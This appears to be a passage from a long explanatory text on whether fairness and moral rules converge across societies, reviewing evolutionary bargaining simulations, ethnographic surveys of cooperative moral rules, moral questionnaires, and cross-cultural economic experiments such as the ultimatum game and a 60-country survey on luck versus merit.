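In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) estimated how often populations get stuck in mixtures of unequal demands. They simulated 100,000 populations whose members divided ten dimes, starting each from a random mixture of strategies and letting strategies spread in proportion to their success. In 62,209 populations, everyone came to demand five. Another 27,469 ended in a mixture of people demanding four and six, and most of the rest in a mixture of three and seven. Equal division was the most common result,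 and extremely unequal mixtures were rare, but 62% is far too low to support the claim that any learner would reach equal division.

Fair division becomes more likely if people tend to meet others with the same strategy. Let e be the extra chance of meeting someone with the same strategy, as a fraction of the chance of meeting someone with a different one. Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, proved that with three possible demands (1/3, 1/2 and 2/3) and e = 1/5, any population that contains some fair demanders ends up entirely fair. The greedy meet one another more often and get nothing when they do, so the unequal mixture settles at 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy, still with an average of 1/3 each. A rare fair demander gets half from another fair demander with probability 1/5, and half from a modest person with probability 4/5 × 5/8. The average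 is 0.35, more than 1/3, so fair demands spread. By the same calculation, they spread for any e above 1/6.

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, objected that only fair demanders have a reason to seek out their own kind, since the modest get their third from anyone and the greedy would rather avoid each other. In simulations where only the fair sought each other out, with e = 0.2, the unequal mixture came back. By Skyrms's formulas, a rare fair demander then averages only 0.30, less than the third that the modest get, and e would have to exceed 1/3 for fair demanders to spread. When the greedy also avoided one another, D'Arms and colleagues found that about 67% more starting populations ended in the unequal mixture. Skyrms replied that small changes to the model in which everyone meets their own kind more often would not alter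 its behaviour, and that the result holds under many rules for how successful strategies spread. This is true, but the objection concerns a larger change. Like tends to meet like when people learn from their parents and live near them, but this is much less clear among strangers who choose their partners cleverly.

Bargaining with neighbours can make fair division much more likely. Alexander and Skyrms also placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each bargained with eight neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. More than 99.5% of the trials ended with everyone demanding half, after an average of about 16 generations. Behind the border of a fair patch, a player earns 5 dimes from each of eight neighbours, or 40 in total. A player just across the border who demands six gets nothing from the three fair neighbours and at most 30 from the other five, so the fair patch grows. When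 each player bargained with eight others chosen at random, only about 68% of the trials ended in fair division, so most of the improvement came from having fixed neighbours.

D'Arms and colleagues also doubted that people often face this game, since in real life there is rarely a referee who takes the cake away when people fail to agree. They accepted that food can spoil during an argument, and that partners may have to agree on shares before they can hunt at all. *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation* (2022) combined the decisions to cooperate and to divide, so that players bargained only if both had chosen to cooperate. It found that cooperation and fair division were each more likely than when players faced the two games separately.

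Peyton Young applied the idea of stochastic stability to bargaining in 1993. His players remember what earlier opponents demanded, choose the demand that would have done best against them, and occasionally choose at random. In a single population, an equal split is the only arrangement that survives in the long run. When two fixed groups bargain, such as landlords and tenants, the process favours something close to Nash's division, tilted towards whichever side has more information. As with the stag hunters, the wait can be very long. Alexander and Skyrms calculate that in a population of 10,000 stuck with demands of four and six, 1,334 of those demanding six would have to try five at the same time to move the population to an equal split.

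### Binmore's account of fairness

In *Natural Justice* (2005) and earlier books, Ken Binmore argues that fairness norms exist to select among the equilibria that the folk theorem allows. A group that can agree on one without fighting has an advantage over a group that can't. Because the norm selects an equilibrium, Binmore doesn't need to assume that people are unselfish.

Binmore proposes that humans choose a division by imagining a bargain made without knowing who will end up in which position, an idea he shares with the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. He thinks people would agree on the utilitarian division if some outside power could hold them to the bargain. Without such a power, whoever drew the worse position could refuse to comply and demand another draw, so the bargain can last only if both positions are equally good, which leads to the egalitarian division.

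Both divisions require an exchange rate between A's utility and B's. On Binmore's account, all humans inherit the imagined bargain, but the rate depends on their culture and changes as people learn. Suppose A and B's culture counts a unit of B's utility as a third of a unit of A's. The egalitarian rule then gives A 50 units, as Nash's does. The utilitarian rule also allows this division, since it is indifferent among all those that give B no more than 70. Binmore argues that cultural change will push the exchange rate towards this value in the long run, so that what people call fair comes to match what they would have got by bargaining hard.

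If Binmore is right, all humans share the same form of fairness, but its content varies and comes to reflect bargaining power over time. His account is hard to test because nobody can observe the exchange rate directly, and almost any division of the 100 units is egalitarian at some rate. It also gives no reason to expect the imagined bargain in learners that never had to share food in small bands, although they would still need some way to choose an equilibrium.

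### Unequal customs from meaningless labels

In Skyrms's model, anyone may meet anyone, and agents can't see what type they are facing, whereas real people can usually see quite a lot about each other. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) labelled half of 100 simulated agents "dark" and the other half "light". The labels meant nothing, and the agents were otherwise the same. Each could demand 30, 50 or 70% of a good. Agents remembered the labels and demands of their last 20 opponents, and usually chose the demand that would have done best against those with the current opponent's label.

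From some random starting points, the agents came to split everything equally. In one run, after 225 rounds, agents shared equally with others of their own label, but dark agents demanded 70 from light ones, who asked for only 30. This pattern is an equilibrium because, when the two types meet, a light agent who asks for 50 gets nothing and a dark agent who asks for 50 gives up 20. In another run, the dark agents shared equally among themselves and dominated the light ones, who also failed to agree with one another and wasted much of what they had to divide.

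Random demands overturn the unequal custom more easily than the equal one. Under the equal custom, an agent stops demanding 50 only after more than 40% of remembered opponents have demanded 70. Under the unequal custom, a dark agent does better by demanding 50 instead of 70 once more than about 29% (2/7) of remembered light opponents have demanded 50. Axtell and colleagues show that, with a long enough memory and a much larger population, equality therefore prevails in the very long run. But even with just ten agents of each label, they saw so few escapes from the class system that they didn't try to measure how long it lasts.

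In these simulations the two customs are equally efficient and differ only in who benefits. Selection for efficiency therefore doesn't favour the equal split here, although it does in a population without labels. The convergent result is that agents find some stable way to divide the whole good.

O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, surveys later models and concludes that unfairness is the normal result wherever people recognise social categories, treat members of different categories differently, and learn to do what benefits them. That may be too strong as a general rule, since O'Connor also reports that in the model with demands of 30, 50 and 70, two groups reached the fair custom more often than either unfair one. The conclusion is more convincing when the groups differ in more than their labels.

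Suppose that when bargaining fails, members of one group get 20 from other resources and members of the other group get nothing. If the custom is an equal split, members of the poorer group start asking for 30 once more than 40% of the richer group demand 70. Members of the richer group do so only once more than two-thirds of the poorer group demand 70. O'Connor describes a model in which groups with a better disagreement point (what they get if bargaining fails) usually ended up with more, and another in which a group's current advantage improved its later disagreement point, so that one group always ended up permanently ahead.

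Even a group's size can affect how much its members get. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population and people meet at random, about nine in ten of its members' meetings are with the majority, while only about one in ten of the majority's meetings are with the minority. The minority therefore learns faster how to treat the other group. It often learns first to make the safe, low demand, and the majority then slowly learns to take advantage. O'Connor cites a laboratory experiment in which smaller groups of people tended to lose out in this way. When high demands yield more on average despite the risk, the minority's faster learning can work in its favour.

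Unfair customs also depend on people being unable to change their category. O'Connor reports that in models where people can adopt a different label, those who get the small share switch, and the population behaves as if it had no labels. Labels that are hard to read have a similar but weaker effect. Members of a more powerful group do better by adopting markers that others can't copy, which helps keep the unequal custom in place.

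## Moral rules in the ethnographic record

Bargaining models allow many customs, fair and unfair, and can't show which ones people regard as right. Ethnographers have recorded what people regard as right in hundreds of societies. If the rules that solve cooperation problems appeared as moral rules in one society after another, that would suggest that humans, at least, converge on praising these rules, even if they don't always follow them.

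### Seven problems and seven rules

Morality-as-cooperation is the theory that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, derive seven moral rules from it:

| Problem | Solution | Rule | What people should condemn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives carry copies of the same genes | Help relatives | Family | Neglecting kin |
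| People gain by coordinating | Join a group and follow its conventions | Group loyalty | Betrayal |
| Free-riders exploit those who help | Help those who help in return | Reciprocity | Cheating |
| A contest, for the stronger side | Display strength | Bravery | Cowardice |
| A contest, for the weaker side | Give way | Respect for superiors | Disrespect |
| A disputed good that can be divided | Divide it | Fairness | Favouritism |
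| A disputed good that someone already holds | Leave it with the holder | Property | Theft |

The idea behind treating bravery and deference as cooperation is that when two rivals compare their strength through displays and the weaker one backs down, both avoid a fight that could injure them. Fairness here means dividing a good according to bargaining power, so shares are equal only when the parties are equally powerful.

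Curry and colleagues predict that people everywhere will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good. Their one exception is that people may condemn a form of cooperation when it gets in the way of a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank.

### Reading 3,460 paragraphs

To test the prediction, Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of thousands of ethnographies. They took a random sample of 60 societies, stratified by region. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in each society for more than a year and knew the language. The team collected paragraphs that the archive indexes under ethics or norms, and searched for others with combinations of words such as "moral" and "betray". This produced 3,460 different paragraphs from 603 sources, dating from 1704 to 2009.

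Co-authors Curry and Mullins each read every paragraph and decided whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They compared notes and kept 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. A third person, who didn't know the hypothesis, coded those paragraphs independently.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was 0.58 overall, which is moderate, and ranged from 0.14 for fairness to 0.75 for property. The fairness codes matched in 1,241 of 1,426 paragraphs (87%), but both sets contained so few cases of fairness that chance alone would have produced 85% agreement. The third coder had counted general praise for sharing as fairness, while the authors wanted to count only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute.

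All three coders then discussed their disagreements until none remained. They finally counted 17 passages about fairness, fewer than the 22 they had agreed on at the start. The final figures are therefore not those of a blind coder, and how common each rule appears depends on where the authors drew its boundaries. The direction of the judgments is more secure, because the coders disagreed only about whether a passage counted, never about whether it expressed praise or blame.

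### 961 out of 962

The coders recorded 962 moral judgments, and 961 of them were positive. The exception was from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other passages described the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

The team found praise for respecting property in 90% of the societies, for helping family in 78%, for group loyalty in 73% and for reciprocity in 72%. Praise for respecting superiors appeared in 58%, for bravery in 53% and for fairness in only 15%. No rule was significantly more common in one region than in another.

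A rule may be missing only because no ethnographer wrote it down. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven rules in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43), so the real figures are probably higher. But missing data also weaken the claim that there are no counterexamples. Fairness appeared in nine societies, always as something good. If we treat those nine as a random sample, up to 28% of societies could still condemn fairness, at the usual 95% confidence level. For reciprocity, which appeared in 43 societies, the limit is about 7%.

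The instructions also counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Reciprocity covered trusting people, taking revenge and accepting apologies as well as returning favours and paying debts, so the 72% isn't the share of societies known to praise returning a favour. Curry and colleagues say that praise for positive reciprocity was relatively rare, and an earlier survey they cite found that only 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. Group loyalty is just as broad a category, since it includes following local conventions, which solves a coordination problem, and going to war for one's group, which involves much more than coordination.

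### What presence can't show

Confucius held that a son shouldn't report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi, a later Confucian, taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. The philosopher David Wong mentions both views in a comment on the study. A society that followed Confucius and one that followed Xunzi could both value family and property, and the coders would have recorded the same thing for each.

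Curry and colleagues couldn't measure how strongly people held each value or how they resolved conflicts between values. Their impression was that family came before group in some societies and after it in others, and that people in some societies felt an overwhelming duty to take revenge while others put group harmony first. They expect these rankings to depend on which kinds of cooperation are most valuable locally, but they didn't test this.

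The rules also differ in content. Nearly every society had some form of property rights, but who could own what varied considerably, and in some cases people could own other people. A society that keeps slaves and one that forbids slavery can both count as respecting property, so the evidence for convergence depends on how finely norms are classified. The record supports convergence quite well for a norm as broad as "respect what belongs to others", but such a broad norm reveals little about the rules a person would have to live under.

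Cultural contact may also make the societies less independent. Curry and colleagues chose their sample to meet Galton's objection to Tylor, but they say it does so only partly. All eleven societies in the sample's Mediterranean region, which stretches from the Scottish Highlands to Somalia, are mostly Christian or mostly Muslim, and these religions share many moral teachings. By the formula given earlier, if the moral views of any two societies in the sample correlated at just 0.05, the 60 would be worth about 15 independent ones. Fifteen independent societies without a counterexample would still be respectable evidence about humans, but much weaker than 961 out of 962 independent observations would be.

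### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by counting words by computer. They listed words and phrases for each rule, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "split the difference" for fairness, then expanded the lists with a database of related words and removed the irrelevant results. The program calculated what percentage of the words in each paragraph came from each list, covering 9,653 paragraphs, all from the archive's ethics category.

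This is much faster than reading, but a paragraph saying that helping one's family is good gets the same score as one saying that it is bad, as Alfano and colleagues point out. The larger study can therefore confirm only that ethnographers writing about ethics in many societies use words related to the seven behaviours, not that people everywhere approve of those behaviours.

Even as a detector of topics, the program is rough. Alfano and colleagues checked it on 2,436 paragraphs from the original 60 societies. Human coders had found family values in 138 of them. The program flagged 579, including 110 of the 138. It was right about 80% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would have been right 94% of the time. Its agreement with the human coders, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family. This is how often each method found the rules:

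| Rule | Human coders, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, other 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

(The program also counted generosity as bravery, which the human coders didn't.)

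Alfano and colleagues argue that the program makes similar errors in both groups of societies, so the rules are probably about as common in the other 196 as in the original 60. That is a reasonable guess, but the program found all seven rules less often in the new societies, and it is too noisy for us to know whether the difference is real.

One ethnographer found no ideal of honour or of brave, aggressive masculinity among the !Kung San of southern Africa. The !Kung San's heroes were healers, and violent or proud men fitted in badly. According to one account, the Navajo must repay every debt, but according to another, they give help freely and have no idea of a moral obligation to return it. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, Greek shepherds admired a thief who got away with it, and Pashtun parents encouraged their children to steal from other houses.

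Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as conflicts between the seven rules, not as rejections of any of them. This interpretation fits the thefts, which people admired for their daring. It fits the !Kung less well, because the passage describes them as not valuing bravery in fighting at all.

The psychologist Paul Bloom raised the general problem in a comment printed with the study by Curry and colleagues, asking what would falsify the theory. He asked whether a society that didn't respect prior possession would be enough, or the existence of anarchists, who reject deference, or utilitarians, who give relatives no special weight. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for such views and found none in 60 societies, so these people are probably outliers. The reply is fair as far as the survey goes, but the exception for larger forms of cooperation can explain away almost any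 counterexample, as it did with the Chuuk, unless the theory ranks the kinds of cooperation in advance.

### Sex, corpses and sacred cows

Bloom also argued that universal moral approval of cooperation doesn't show that morality is just cooperation, because people moralise much else. They care about what happens to the bodies of the dead, and every culture has moral views about sex, including acts that seem to have nothing to do with being a good cooperative partner. He added that punching someone in the face is wrong anywhere, and that babies object to such acts before they could value bravery or property.

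Curry and colleagues' best reply concerns violence. People don't condemn all harm. They often approve of it as punishment or self-defence, and may consider it neither right nor wrong in war or romantic rivalry. On this view, hitting a stranger is wrong because it is uncooperative. The theory also explains why some harm is acceptable, which a simple rule against harm does not.

Some theorists explain other moral rules as cooperation norms too. Corpses can spread disease, so careless disposal endangers the neighbours. Adultery breaks an exchange of sexual exclusivity for support, and stealing someone's partner resembles theft. Eloping defies the elders who arrange marriages. Some explanations are much more strained, such as the suggestion that people despise masturbation in men because it implies that the man can't attract a mate. With seven cooperative rules to choose from, a theorist could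 probably fit almost any taboo under one of them. The explanation for corpses can at least be tested, since it implies that people should stop caring about remains once they are harmless. But many people would be outraged if someone dug up a grave several centuries old.

Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, say the Indian prohibition on killing cows persists despite causing hunger. Curry and colleagues suggest that people may see the cow as a mother or as a symbol of their group. People may well believe this, but that does not show that the taboo helps them cooperate. Curry and colleagues describe sexual morality as poorly understood and offer their explanations as hypotheses to test.

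Asking people without giving them categories is a more direct way to find out what morality covers. In *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues (2018) asked about 650 people at eight sites, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to townspeople in Siberia, to list up to five things that make someone a good person and five that make someone bad. Generosity, helpfulness and honesty stood out for good people, and theft, dishonesty and violence for bad ones. Most of these concern how people treat one another, as a cooperative theory would predict. But honesty and violence have no clear place among the seven rules, and drug and alcohol use also ranked high among bad behaviours.

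The differences between sites were large. Going to church was the leading mark of a good person in a Fijian village, and violence was the leading mark of a bad one in Mauritius. Among those who also played an economic game, 40 of 76 people in an Indo-Fijian community listed honesty as a mark of a good person, but only 1 of 76 did so in an inland village on the Pacific island of Tanna. Each person could give at most five answers, so some may have valued honesty without listing it. Speaking politely ranked high for both Indo-Fijians and Indo-Mauritians and hardly anywhere else, and Purzycki and colleagues suggest that the two communities inherited this value from a common source in India. If so, they are not independent cases, which is Galton's objection on a small scale.

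Rules about cooperation seem to vary less between countries than rules about sex. The supplement to the study by Curry and colleagues summarises a reanalysis by Jason Weeden and Kurzban of survey answers from about 90 countries. The country people lived in accounted for 9% of the variation in their judgments on cooperative matters such as lying, but 22% on matters such as homosexuality. We would expect this if cooperation problems pushed societies towards similar answers and sexual rules depended more on local history. It also suggests that convergence, where it occurs, covers only part of morality.

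### Do the seven rules hang together?

Researchers use questionnaires to test a different claim, that the seven rules are separate parts of people's morality. *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) presents one in which respondents first rate how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, then say whether they agree with particular moral statements. The test is whether the answers fall into seven clusters. If they do, people who score high on one family question will tend to score high on the others, whatever they think about property.

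The results from other countries are mixed. *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* (Yilmaz, Harma and Doğruyol, 2021) found the expected clusters in the relevance questions but not in the agreement questions. *Cross-Cultural Validation of the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire in Brazil* reports similar results from two samples totalling 813 people. *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran* (Nejat and Hazrati, 2025) found that seven clusters fitted the answers of 552 people well, although the agreement questions on bravery, on fairness and on property were only weakly related to others on the same topic. *Mapping Moral Dimensions in Italy* (Frisari, Kosic and Vecchione, 2026) surveyed 693 people and found that both sets of questions worked.

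This is moderate evidence for seven distinct concerns, but not for universal approval of them. The clusters would look the same in a country where half the people thought property unimportant, as long as people's answers about property were correlated with one another. The sample is also narrow, with two mostly Catholic countries and two mostly Muslim ones.

The main rival theory, moral foundations theory, originally proposed five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The same question on its questionnaire can mean different things in different places. A question about love of one's country might measure group loyalty in one country and attitudes to the government in another. If so, a higher average score in the first country doesn't show that its people are more loyal. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, cite a test in 27 countries in which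 the short version of the questionnaire didn't measure the same things everywhere, and note that the scores of Iranians and Americans can't be compared directly. By contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports support for all five concerns across 30 societies, though individual questions related to them differently in Western and other cultures.

Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire using data from 25 populations and split fairness into equality, where everyone should get the same, and proportionality, where people should get what their contribution deserves. The ethnographic surveys counted both kinds of division in a single fairness category, so two societies that agreed on the importance of fairness could disagree about every division in which people had contributed different amounts. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports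 that purity was the concern most strongly related to cultural differences in Atari and colleagues' data.

### Kinship and the reach of the rules

Societies also differ in whom their moral rules protect and how they enforce them. In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, the economist Benjamin Enke (2017) connects these differences to family structure. He found that where extended families have historically been tightly knit, people readily help members of their own group but distrust outsiders and are more willing to cheat them. These societies enforce cooperation through loyalty to the community, revenge, shame in front of others, and ideas of purity and disgust. Where family ties are looser, people tend to hold values that apply to everyone, feel guilt even when nobody is watching, and punish wrongdoers even when doing so leaves them worse off.

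Both systems sustain cooperation, and coders looking for reciprocity and group loyalty would probably find them in both. But an act such as cheating a stranger may be a minor matter under one and a serious wrong under the other. If Enke is right, purity may also have more to do with cooperation than Bloom allowed, because it belongs to one of the two systems for enforcing cooperation. Even then, purity would be a local means of enforcement, not a rule that every society needs.

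The evidence is correlational, so something else might shape both family structure and morality. However, Enke found the pattern among historical ethnic groups, modern countries, ethnic groups within a country, and migrants. The last two comparisons make it less likely that national laws or wealth explain everything, and the result for migrants suggests that people keep these rules when they move.

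## Experiments on fairness and cooperation across societies

People don't always do what they praise, and knowing that a society values fairness gives little idea of how large a share its members consider fair. Since the 1980s, economists have studied both how people behave and what they consider fair by having them divide real money, first in universities and later in villages, herding camps and national surveys.

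### Three games

In the ultimatum game, Ann receives 10 dollars and offers part of it to Ben, who doesn't know who she is. If Ben accepts, they divide the money as she proposed. If he refuses, both get nothing. They play only once. If both care only about money, Ben should accept any positive offer, so Ann should offer the smallest possible amount. A norm of equal shares could still be an equilibrium, because if Ben would refuse anything under 5 dollars, Ann does best to offer 5. But that equilibrium isn't subgame perfect, because if Ben cares only about money, he wouldn't carry out the threat.

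The dictator game is the same except that Ben can't refuse. The public goods game is the shared-pool game from the discussion of punishment, in which contributions benefit the whole group but a selfish player contributes nothing.

In the ultimatum game, university students offer 40 to 45% of the money on average, most often exactly half, and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. Stakes as high as three months' income hardly change these results. In the dictator game, students give 20 to 30% on average, though the most common gift is nothing. In public goods games, they contribute 40 to 60% on average, and most put in either everything or nothing.

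### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found a very different pattern among the Machiguenga, who practise slash-and-burn farming in the Peruvian Amazon. Their average offer in the ultimatum game was 26%. More than three-quarters of the 21 offers were below 30%, but responders refused only one. Ten of the offers were for 20% or less. If the Machiguenga refused such offers as often as students do, there would be only about a 1% chance of at most one refusal among the ten.

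Henrich and eleven other fieldworkers then took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, for stakes worth at least a day's wages. In 2001, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, reported average offers from 26% to 58%. Two societies offered more than half, the Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales (58%), and the Aché of Paraguay (51%). The team's fuller account of 2005, *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, revised several figures and put the Aché at 48%, which left only the Lamalera above half. These are some of the revised results:

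| Society | Average offer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 (low offers invented by the researcher) |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |

Proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any society. In about half of the societies, however, responders accepted nearly every offer, as selfish players would. This is weak evidence about the Aché, because few of them received a low offer. But almost half of the Tsimane offers were at or below 30%, and nobody refused one. So refusing a low offer from a stranger is common among students but not universal among adults.

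People can also refuse offers for very different reasons. The Hadza refused 9 of 21 offers of 20% or less, which looks like anger at being offered so little. The Au and Gnau refused offers above half nearly as often as offers below it. Henrich and colleagues attribute this to local gift-giving customs, under which accepting a large gift, even an unsolicited one, creates an obligation that the giver can call in at any time. People who refused generous offers may have been avoiding that obligation.

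Generous offers are also ambiguous, because a proposer who fears refusal may offer a lot without caring about fairness. For each society with enough refusals, the team estimated which offer would have earned proposers the most. In about half of these societies, the average offer was clearly higher. But in six of them it was only slightly higher than what a very pessimistic proposer might have thought necessary, so caution could explain much of the apparent generosity.

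The dictator game removes the fear of rejection because the recipient cannot refuse the offer. Orma herders in Kenya gave an average of 31% of the stake, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%, which is between 60 and 86% of what the same groups offered in the ultimatum game. Few or no participants in these three societies gave nothing.

### Markets and joint work

The researchers ranked the societies on two features. The first was how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperating with people outside the immediate family. The Machiguenga ranked at the bottom because each family produces nearly everything it needs, and the Lamalera at the top because a whaling canoe needs a crew of a dozen or more. The second, which they called market integration, combined rankings for trade, settlement size and political complexity. Societies that ranked higher on either feature tended to make higher offers.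 Together the two features explained 47% of the variation between societies in average offers (68% in the 2001 analysis, which used a narrower measure of market contact).

By the regression in the later paper, the predicted average offer is

0.261 + 0.021 × (rank for joint work) + 0.012 × (rank for market integration).

For the Lamalera, with ranks of 7 and 9, the formula gives 52%, against an actual 57%. For the Machiguenga, with ranks of 1 and 4.5, it gives 34%, against an actual 26%. The formula puts the two societies in the right order but underestimates the gap between them.

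The rankings were fairly subjective. The fieldworkers stood in a line and swapped places with their neighbours until everyone agreed on the order. With so few societies, a few misjudged ranks might matter, although the results held when the team swapped adjacent ranks one pair at a time. Henrich and colleagues also say they can't tell whether markets make people fairer or fairness makes trade easier.

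Within societies, market contact predicted very little about individual offers. In six of the seven societies with data on wage labour and ultimatum offers (all but the Orma), people who worked for wages offered no more than their neighbours who didn't. Sex, age, schooling and wealth rarely mattered either. It seems more likely that people learned a rule their whole community shared than that they learned fairness from their own dealings in markets, which should have made those who traded most the most generous. Still, group membership accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so two Tsimane could easily differ more than the average Tsimane and the average Hadza.

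The team later ran a second round of experiments, using the share of their food that people bought as a better measure of market contact. Offers again rose with market contact. People who followed a world religion such as Islam or Christianity also made more equal offers, though not in every game.

This second round included a game in which a third person watches a dictator divide money and can pay to fine the dictator. Some people in every society paid to punish, and more did so as the division became more unequal, but the share who punished varied widely across societies. People in larger communities punished more. We would expect this from the theory of reputation, because strangers who don't know one another's records need some other way to deter meanness.

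### Do the games measure fairness?

Henrich and colleagues suggest that players in an unfamiliar experiment look for a similar everyday situation and follow its rule. The Orma called the public goods game a *harambee* game, after their village collections for schools and roads, and contributed 58% of their money to the public pool. Aché hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp and say the hunt failed. Others then find the meat and share it among everyone, and some Aché may have treated the money in the experiment the same way. The Machiguenga, who share little outside the family, contributed 22%, half as much as University of Michigan students in an identical experiment.

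This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the claim that the games compare how much different peoples care about fairness. If a Machiguenga proposer sees the money as his own, we can't infer from a low offer how he would divide a fish he and a neighbour caught together.

Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, argues more generally against treating the games as measuring instruments. The philosopher Francesco Guala had compared the ultimatum game to a portable thermometer for sensitivity to social norms. Jiménez-Buedo replies that thermometers became reliable only because scientists refined both the concept of temperature and the devices for measuring it, using each to correct the other. Users of the games haven't done this. Some take a gift in the dictator game to measure altruism, others take it to measure obedience to norms, and many never define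 what they are measuring. She considers the games useful for testing hypotheses but doubts that scores from different places are comparable.

Wording and procedure change the results. Proposers offer less when the experimenter describes the game as a seller naming a price to a buyer, or when they have won their role in a quiz. Henrich and colleagues note that such changes matter most in the dictator game, where neither a strong norm nor the risk of refusal limits what people give. The researcher who worked with the Aché explained the ultimatum game by comparing it to sharing the fat of a hunted animal, which may have encouraged equal offers.

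Still, differences in procedure can't explain all the variation in offers between societies. The same researcher used the same instructions with two peoples in Ecuador, and the Quichua offered 25% while the Achuar offered 43%. Fehr and Wu (2026) mention similar behavior in ordinary life, such as workers who reduce their effort after a pay cut they consider unfair, and citizens who punish free-riders. I think the safest reading is that the games show which rule people apply when they divide money with a stranger, and that this rule differs between societies.

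### Contributing when others do

When students play the public goods game repeatedly with the same partners, their contributions fall towards zero. One explanation is that many are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more and stop when they notice free-riders. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher and colleagues tested this by asking players how much they would contribute at each possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more as the others gave more, and about a third gave nothing regardless of what the others did. Martin Kocher and colleagues later found conditional cooperators in Austria, Japan and the United States, and they were much more common in the United States than in the other two countries.

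This behaviour resembles tit for tat and is a good candidate for a pattern that recurs across societies. But those three countries are all rich, and the evidence from small-scale societies is less direct. Most Aché and Tsimane players contributed a middling amount, and hardly any contributed nothing. They played only once, so the results don't show whether they would have matched what others gave.

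### Luck and merit in 60 countries

A proposer's offer mixes ideas of fairness with greed and fear of refusal. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026) avoids these other motives by asking people to divide money between two others. In 2018 the Gallup World Poll put the choice to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which together hold about 80% of the world's population. Each participant was matched with a pair of real workers who had done a job online, one earning 6 dollars and the other nothing. The participant could leave the earnings alone, move a quarter of them to the other worker, or split them equally.

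The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three situations. In the first, a lottery had decided who got the money. In the second, the more productive worker had earned it. The third was like the first, except that half of any money moved was lost, so an equal split left each worker with 2 dollars instead of 3.

The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure the inequality that participants chose. For two workers, it is the difference between their incomes divided by the sum, so it is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for the partial transfer and 0 for an equal split. According to *A global geography of justice*, an account of the working paper in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, the average was 0.366 when the inequality came from luck, 0.417 when it came from luck but redistribution was costly, and 0.678 when it came from productivity. In an early analysis that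 Almås and colleagues presented in 2020, productivity raised the coefficient by 0.26 instead of 0.31, and cost raised it by the same 0.05. In both analyses, the source of the inequality affected the coefficient at least five times as much as the cost of reducing it.

People in many countries prefer earned to unearned inequality, but they differ sharply in how much inequality from luck they accept. Norwegians accepted the least inequality from a lottery, and people in China, Vietnam and India accepted the most. AlphaGalileo's news release *Luck or merit?* reports that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance. Knowing that the winner had been more productive changed choices least in India and China, and most in Canada, Australia, Portugal and Norway.

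When productivity had determined who earned more, the order of the countries was quite different. People in Bangladesh and Tanzania chose the least inequality, while Americans, like the Chinese and Vietnamese, chose some of the most. So ranking countries on a single scale of how much inequality they accept would be misleading.

Almås and colleagues distinguish three views of fairness. Egalitarians would equalise even earned differences, meritocrats would equalise only differences due to luck, and libertarians would accept both kinds of difference. Since each participant saw only one situation, the researchers estimated the size of each group by comparing participants who saw different ones. For example, if 60% of a country's participants accepted unequal pay for unequal work and 25% accepted unequal pay decided by lottery, about 35% would be meritocrats. Meritocrats were most common in rich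 Western countries, but all three views had substantial support in many places.

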